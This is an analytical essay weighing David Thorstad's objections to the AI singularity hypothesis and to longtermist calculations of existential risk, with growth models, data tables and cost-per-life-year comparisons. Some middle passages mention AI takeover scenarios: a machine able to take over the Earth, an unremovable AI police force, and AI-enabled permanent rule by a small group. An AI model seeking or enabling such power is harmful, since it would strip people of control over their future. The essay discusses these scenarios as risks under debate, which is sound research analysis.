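David Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, it gets proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He argues that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human seems small, but the gap in what they designed is huge, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates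 intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He argues that recalcitrance might be low because an emulated brain could be streamlined once it was running, a system could read the whole Library of Congress, and hardware could improve. Thorstad accepts all of these as ordinary improvements but sees no reason why they would add up to an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross some threshold of general reasoning and then improve itself quickly. Thorstad thinks these suggestions restate the hypothesis without supporting it.

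To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom further supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as Moore's law and software progress might suggest. In his model, this implies that recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Once the system supplies its own design effort, effort rises while recalcitrance falls, and growth becomes hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, given the eighteen-fold fall in productivity, and that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. He is right that Bostrom's history doesn't establish hyperbolic growth, but whether the corrected history counts against an explosion depends on a calculation he doesn't make.

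### A retreat to a weaker claim?

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought wrote *Rebooting the Singularity* in reply to recent sceptics. They split the singularity hypothesis into a strong and a weak version. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, but has much better arguments behind it and faces less serious objections.

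Thorstad objects to this sort of reply. In October 2025 he said on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that people had begun to defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", on which AI improves until it reaches general intelligence, but its improvement need not accelerate or take it orders of magnitude beyond humans. He called that "an entirely different claim" and complained that its defenders cite nobody for the definition. He thinks they are backing away from the claims made in earlier literature. He acknowledged that some critics had built models of explosive growth in reply to him, but said he more often met the change of definition, or readers who agreed that the singularity argument was weak and preferred other arguments for AI risk.

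Thorstad has a good case on the history. Bostrom, Chalmers and Good all wrote about machines far more intelligent than people, and his paper had already set aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. The change also affects a famous argument by Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who relied on speed to explain how a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. Slower growth gives rivals time to catch up and governments time to react. Thorstad adds that defenders must then show how less powerful systems could cause an existential catastrophe, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a later, better-informed generation.

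That last demand is much weaker now that AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. The others stand, but they don't show that the growth described by the weak hypothesis would be safe. Ord considers a case in which AI makes progress ten times faster, with no acceleration after the initial jump and no singularity. Each year would still bring what would have been a decade of progress. Safety researchers, company boards and legislatures would have a tenth of the time they expected, and a lead of a few months over a rival would equal a lead of years at the old pace. People who oversee these systems should care mostly about how fast the systems improve compared with their overseers. So the weak hypothesis isn't enough to support Bostrom's argument, but Thorstad's success against the strong one is less reassuring than it seems.

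### How explosive growth depends on r

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend strong growth directly, with data from machine learning and a mathematical model. Much of this debate depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Efficiency is the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and research effort at any moment is proportional to efficiency. Doubling efficiency requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce is then twice as productive, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are as follows.

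| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 6.3 years |

At r = 1.2, the model reaches infinity after about 9.2 years, even though each doubling takes almost 1.8 times as much research as the last. Progress speeds up even as ideas get harder to find. In a blog post about his paper, Thorstad mistakenly wrote that if each doubling is harder than the last, the pace of doubling will steadily slow, but the paper does not contain this error.

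In Thorstad's semiconductor example, a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while an eighteen-fold rise in research effort makes a little over four. If cumulative effort grew about as fast as annual effort, r for chips was around 5, far above the threshold. This does not mean that an explosion was close, because chips could not do research on chips and the industry needed vast amounts of capital as well as ideas. But it does show that a large fall in research productivity is compatible with explosive growth, so the figure Thorstad cites does not count against such growth without further assumptions about bottlenecks.

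For AI software, the estimates are much closer to the line between slowdown and explosion. Li and colleagues report central estimates by Chan and colleagues that give an r of about 1.39. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson quoted a 90% interval from earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which Kirk-Giannini corrected to 0.82–2.42 after a forum commenter caught a misplaced decimal point. That range includes both slowdown and explosion. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers similarly called the picture mixed but thought that returns to software research could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

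The estimate of r, 1.39, is the ratio of λ, which measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, to β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. The economist Charles Jones's growth theory, which underlies these models, normally takes λ to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ set to 1 and β unchanged, r would be 0.99, and the explosion would disappear. The two numbers come from the same estimation, so one can't simply change λ and keep β, but the result is still fragile.

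### Are copies as good as colleagues?

The worked example assumed that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, because the same computers can then run twice as many AI researchers. A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity* objected that two copies of one system are not like two people with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied by imagining that a leading AI company could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer who works there. The copies would have no new ideas at first, but people retrain and think of new things, and hiring more engineers instead would mean settling for weaker and weaker ones. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but argued that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science usually advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement.

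Suppose that doubling the number of copies raises useful research by only 74%. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 2% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. If r is 2.42, the top of the interval above, growth would still accelerate strongly. Kirk-Giannini says he is confident that copies count for approximately as much as new researchers, but if r is only slightly above 1, even a small shortfall could prevent an explosion.

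Computing power raises a similar difficulty, because new algorithms need testing and a thousand extra researchers sharing the same computers can't run a thousand times as many large experiments. This is the most relevant current form of Thorstad's bottleneck argument. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) still cites his paper among the sceptical analyses, alongside newer work by Whitfill and Wu on whether limited computing power would prevent very rapid growth.

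Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model AI that can do research as well as a person, and they track its computational efficiency. They therefore don't have to measure intelligence, which Thorstad had asked defenders of the hypothesis to clarify. Ord points out that their model shows an explosion in the supply of research labour rather than in intelligence. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could work on making themselves more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. He adds that the step from labour to intelligence still needs to be modelled separately.

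### Why delays matter

The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company designs a model, trains it, and only then uses it to work on the next one. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet this condition because they add up to 2. If no loop can take less than a week, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so there is no singularity, however much each loop adds. Li and colleagues reach the same result for a fixed delay in deploying improvements.

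Some self-improvement loops are short, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, which can take seconds. But Ord expects such gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves, which takes months. Developing a new way of making chips can take decades. One path he finds quite plausible is faster-than-exponential growth while AI shortens the loops, then very fast exponential growth once the loops can't get any shorter, then a plateau.

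This supports Thorstad on the mathematics, since growth towards a vertical asymptote is harder to get than the economists' models suggest. It supports him much less on the practical question, because growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic, and a plateau reached only after many orders of magnitude would come too late to address worries about the growth before it.

### The record in 2026

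*AI 2027* brought the idea of an AI research feedback loop to a wide public in 2025, and Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he found it disheartening. He considers the team behind it serious people who could have done better. In his view, they packaged their research as a story, much of that research had not been done, and the rest did not adequately support their conclusions. He worries that writers who persuade people without getting them to think through the argument will spread any errors they make. This worry has some basis, since an updated version of the team's own timelines model put the median date for superhuman AI coders at 2029 or 2030, later than in the story. But the updated model still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Thorstad's complaint is mainly about the standard of argument, and the growth of AI research since then is better evidence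 on whether the loop exists.

Li and colleagues discuss a report that OpenAI published in September 2026 about its own research organisation. According to the report, by mid-August the company's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and staff were running more experiments and handing over more complex tasks. OpenAI also noted that computing power had grown and that people still had to steer the work. These figures are not estimates of r.

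Automating a large share of research also need not make it much faster. If AI instantly did the tasks that used to fill a quarter of a research staff's time, and nothing else changed, the research would go only about 1.33 times as fast. The gain could be larger if the AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic explains why the gain from automating a quarter of the work is so small. It also implies that most of the acceleration would come late, as AI took over the last human tasks.

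Checking results may be among the last of those tasks. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, and a day later three were removed from the collection because of a sign error. Li and colleagues take this as a reminder that producing a result is different from validating it and putting it to use. They conclude that OpenAI's reports make the feedback loop more concrete but do not establish that it is strong enough to cause explosive growth. On that reading, AI already does some of the work of building its successors, but no one has yet provided the strong evidence of an explosion that Thorstad demands.

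Such evidence might come late, however. Li and colleagues derived a formula for how many improvements an ideal observer, who sees each one as it arrives, would need to tell acceleration from a steady pace. With Chan and colleagues' estimates, and with improvements of 10% each and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 29, by which point efficiency would have risen about sixteenfold. If the first doubling took a little over four months, reaching that point would take roughly eleven months of a run that lasts seventeen in the model. Those figures assume that AI already does all the research, whereas at OpenAI people were still steering it.

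## Is reducing existential risk the best use of money and careers?

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that if the worries about AI are right and humanity runs a high risk of extinction this century, this mostly weakens the case for donors to spend more on reducing the risk, even though it seems to strengthen it. If risk is high now and will stay high, humanity probably won't last long whatever anyone does today, so there is less future to save.

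The paper illustrates the point with two cases. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive it, should spend a lot on surviving. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die before the year ends, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

### The constant-risk model

The simplest version of the argument uses a model that Thorstad takes from Ord. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century is then worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r, the expected value of all later centuries, for a total of v/r. If r is 20%, the total is 5v.

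Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of getting v/r by fr, so the gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

A higher r means there is more danger to remove, but it makes survival less valuable in the same proportion, so the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on r. A 10% cut is worth 0.1v whether it takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 0.2% to 0.18%. If a project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v when the risk is 20%.

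More generous assumptions still leave the value of reducing risk modest when risk is high. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, and let v be the value of the present century. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 4.5v if risk is a constant 20% per century, compared with 49,950v if it is 0.2%. If every century instead has the same value, cutting risk by 10% in all of them would gain only about 0.56v at a starting risk of 20%.

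These numbers are small only by longtermist standards. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion years of human life, so 0.1v is a hundred billion life-years. Under the model, reducing extinction risk could therefore still be a good use of money, but its value is no longer so vast that the cost and the chance of success hardly matter. A project that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would be worth one life-year, and a donor could easily do better.

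### How much rests on the time of perils

The result is very different if risk is going to fall. If risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century after that, surviving this century is worth 10,000v instead of 5v. A 10% cut in this century's risk, from 20% to 18%, then gains 200v, 2,000 times as much as before.

The table shows how the gain depends on how long the high risk lasts and how far the risk falls afterwards. *High risk, low reward* gives the figures for two centuries or more, and the one-century column uses the same formula.

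| Risk per century after the perils | 1 century of peril | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

So a pessimist who thinks that existential risk is high now, and that reducing it has astronomical value, must also believe that the time of perils will be short and that humanity will be extremely safe afterward. Thorstad finds this odd, because pessimists think that risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be even more powerful.

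Settling other planets is one proposed way to end the time of perils. It would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, against 1 in 6 for all existential risk. Most of his total comes from AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a machine able to take over the Earth. Colonies many light years apart would be much safer, but they won't exist for millennia, and the table shows that reducing risk would have little value if the time of perils lasted that long.

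Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how this would reduce risk by orders of magnitude. Suppose, as an example of greater unity, that a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone instead of only its own people. Its concern would cover twenty times as many people, which is a big improvement but much less than the argument requires.

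Thorstad has more respect for an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In this model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a well-run society moves workers and research into safety and eventually drives risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly blame technology. Safety research can also create risks, because a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. The main result also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, while pessimists complain that they spend far too little.

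### Could AI end the danger?

The most popular argument is that advanced AI will either destroy humanity or make it safe. Thorstad mentions it only in a footnote to the paper, setting it aside for lack of space. The EA Forum's entry on the *time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who suggests that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and that AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

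Thorstad told Into AI Safety that people who expect AI to have such powers must explain where the powers would come from, and that they are relying on a singularity. This seems too strong. The argument does require extremely capable AI, but that AI could take a few centuries to arrive. Even steady improvement of 2% a year would make AI a thousand times better within four centuries. If that were enough to end the time of perils, a 10% cut in risk today would still gain about 102v.

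It also depends on that AI staying aligned and keeping every other danger under control for a very long time, which is harder to support. An AI police force that nobody could remove might itself be an existential catastrophe if the wrong people controlled it. 80,000 Hours lists permanent rule by a small group with the help of AI among the world's most pressing problems.

Defenders have a good answer to Thorstad's point about ever more powerful technology. If most of the risk from AI comes from building the first systems that are more capable than people, humanity has to get through that only once, and the risk could then fall sharply. But some technologies stay dangerous, as nuclear weapons have ever since their invention. Much of the disagreement about the time of perils is over whether the danger from AI would be temporary or permanent.

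### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to calculations that longtermists have published.

Thorstad begins by distinguishing cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over a long period, from the risk in a single century. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 10^8 lives. That figure requires the reduction to apply to cumulative risk over the whole billion years. To have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving that long at a constant risk, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. The seemingly tiny reduction is therefore enormous, and most of it lies in centuries that people today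 can barely influence.

This objection also depends on whether there is a time of perils. If risk were 10% a century for three centuries and then zero, cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points would cut the cumulative risk by 0.0081 points, so Bostrom's shortcut would be only slightly wrong.

Thorstad's second charge is that longtermists ignore background risk. His example is a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and they left out every other threat. The table uses one of their three estimates of biological risk. The second and third rows are Thorstad's corrections, and the last two apply the same inputs to a time of perils.

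| Assumption | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| No other threats (Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | $18–50 |
| Total risk of 20% per century; project works in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% per century; project works only in this one | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk of 20% for two centuries, then none; project works only in this one | $22–63 |
| 1% chance that risk disappears in this way, 99% that it stays at 20% | About $2,100–5,900 |

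Thorstad compares these costs with roughly $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. His corrections move the estimated cost from below that benchmark to far above it. With Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of biological risk, the cost is $250 to $1,000 per life-year if the project works only in this century, which is still above the benchmark. The original figure was nearly right if safety is two centuries away, as the fourth row shows.

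The remaining mistake is in estimating future population. Longtermists often multiply the number of people a planet or galaxy could support by how long it will remain habitable. William MacAskill's version gives 5 × 10^16 future people on Earth alone. Demographers instead estimate how many children people will have, and most expect the world's population to start falling within about a century. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no extinction risk.

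Thorstad acknowledges that a forecast of birth rates over many centuries is very uncertain. It is also of little use for predicting the number of digital minds, which someone could program to multiply. And if he is right, longtermists could still focus on the long-term future. He himself raises the possibility that they might decide raising the birth rate matters more than preventing extinction.

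In another paper, *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the best thing to do may rarely be whatever is best for the distant future. The probability of a lasting effect may shrink faster than the size of the effect grows, and possible good and bad effects may cancel out. He allows that a few decisions might be exceptions, so this argument limits longtermism without refuting it.

### Is a small chance of safety enough?

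Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, grants that these corrections reduce the value of preventing extinction but denies that they reduce it by nearly enough to undermine the case for prioritizing it. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one disaster, would survive long enough to reach it, the value is divided by 100. If there is only a 1% chance that people will try to create as large a population as they can, it is divided by another 100. For a longtermist who began with 10^52 future people, or even 10^30, the value would still be very large after being divided by 10,000.

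He also argues more generally that Thorstad's models imply that the chance of a long future falls about as fast as its value rises. If someone gives some weight to a model in which this isn't so, that model will dominate the calculation. The example above supports this. A 10% cut is worth 200v if lasting safety follows this century and 0.1v if risk stays constant, so the first possibility contributes most of the expected value once its probability exceeds 1 in 2,000.

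A forum critique, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects to the models on other grounds. It cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. It also argues that constant risk could be lower than people think. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng believed that Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds Stern's figure and a tenth of it equally credible should average the survival times they imply, not the risks themselves. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at the higher rate and 10,000 at the lower, so the expected future is 5,500 years, equivalent to a risk of about 0.018% a year. Removing a fixed amount of risk is considerably more valuable at that lower rate.

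These replies show that Thorstad can't win by arguing that lasting safety is merely unlikely. But a small chance of safety doesn't settle the comparison with global health either. In the last row of the biosecurity table, a 1% chance still leaves the project 20 to 60 times as expensive as the benchmark. Bentham's Bulldog also needs a vast population to get the overwhelming result, so he has to count on space settlement or digital minds. He suggests that a civilisation might create enormous numbers of happy digital minds even if it lasted only 10,000 years. He also appeals to the possibility of infinite value, but a commenter named Arepo pointed out that if any chance of infinite value makes an action infinitely good in expectation, then every action is infinitely good.

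Thorstad answers, as he did with his "time of carols", that nobody may simply assign 1% to a detailed story about the next million years. This is a fair demand, but it isn't enough with 10^52 people at stake, because even a probability of 10^-10 would leave 10^42 expected lives. He would have to defend a far smaller probability, reject the population figure, or refuse to follow expected value this far. He told Into AI Safety that he isn't sure about the last option. He would like to give less weight to tiny chances of huge gains, but finds it hard to do so without strange results. For example, if there is an upper limit to how good the world can be, adding any number of happy people to a world near that limit makes almost no difference.

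Another commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post observed that the argument had shifted from the claim that dangerous technology threatens a huge future to the claim that the same technology, used well, might remove every other danger and make a huge future possible. The commenter thought many people, including funders, would find this less attractive, and repeated the earlier complaint that calculations were missing. In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) examined the case for prioritising existential risk that relies on a time of perils. The paper is part of a Rethink Priorities series on whether maximising expected value favours reducing existential risk over everything else.

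### Donations

Thorstad wants donors to spend more on poverty and disease. He told Into AI Safety that effective altruism had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from saving lives at $5,000 each to "very expensive salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford". The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, counted about $180 million for AI safety in 2024 from all the funders he could trace. About $136 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, which gave roughly twice as much to global health. "Billions" is therefore much too high for AI safety that year, but $180 million is still enough to save tens of thousands of lives at $5,000 each.

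He also advises donors to ask where their money ends up. Mosquito nets and cash transfers move wealth from rich countries to poor ones, while a grant to a Californian research lab adds to the wealth of Silicon Valley. This matters to someone whose main concern is inequality, but it is a weaker argument about how much good the money does, because the work could be worth the high salaries. For example, most of the scientists who develop vaccines for poor countries are also well paid.

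### Careers

None of Thorstad's blog series is about career advice, but his criticism is relevant to it because ranking causes is central to the work of 80,000 Hours. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduced the organisation's ranking in January, with power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it no longer actively investigates problems unconnected with advanced AI.

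80,000 Hours ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them. It thinks AGI could arrive within a decade and could affect everything else on its list. It also counts fewer than 10,000 people working to reduce the risks from AI, and its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at only about 1,000. It admits that its order is probably wrong in places and that a person may do 100 times as much good in a job that suits them better, which can outweigh the ranking.

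80,000 Hours gives longtermism as one reason for its ranking of problems. But it says that even if future generations and animals didn't count, AI and pandemics could plausibly still come first because they threaten people alive today, provided AGI is transformative and could arrive by 2030. If its other assumptions were wrong too, global health might come first.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Someone who gives $20,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000 saves 160 people. With eight billion people alive, a career in AI safety would save as many in expectation if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 50 million. If 1,000 researchers together reduced it by 1 in 10,000, each would save an average of 800 people in expectation, five times as many as the donor. However, an extra researcher would probably achieve less than the average, and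 some safety research might increase the danger by helping companies build powerful systems sooner. Researchers can also run trials to measure how many deaths mosquito nets prevent, but nobody could detect a change in extinction risk as small as 1 in 50 million.

Thorstad's three corrections do little to weaken this argument, because it counts only people who are already alive. *High risk, low reward* concedes that some projects may be worth funding for those people's sake. To resist the argument, Thorstad has to show that AI is unlikely to kill them, or that safety research does little to prevent those deaths. He thinks the risk is much lower than most longtermists believe, but he bases this on his criticism of the arguments about power-seeking and self-improvement, not on his work on the value of the future.
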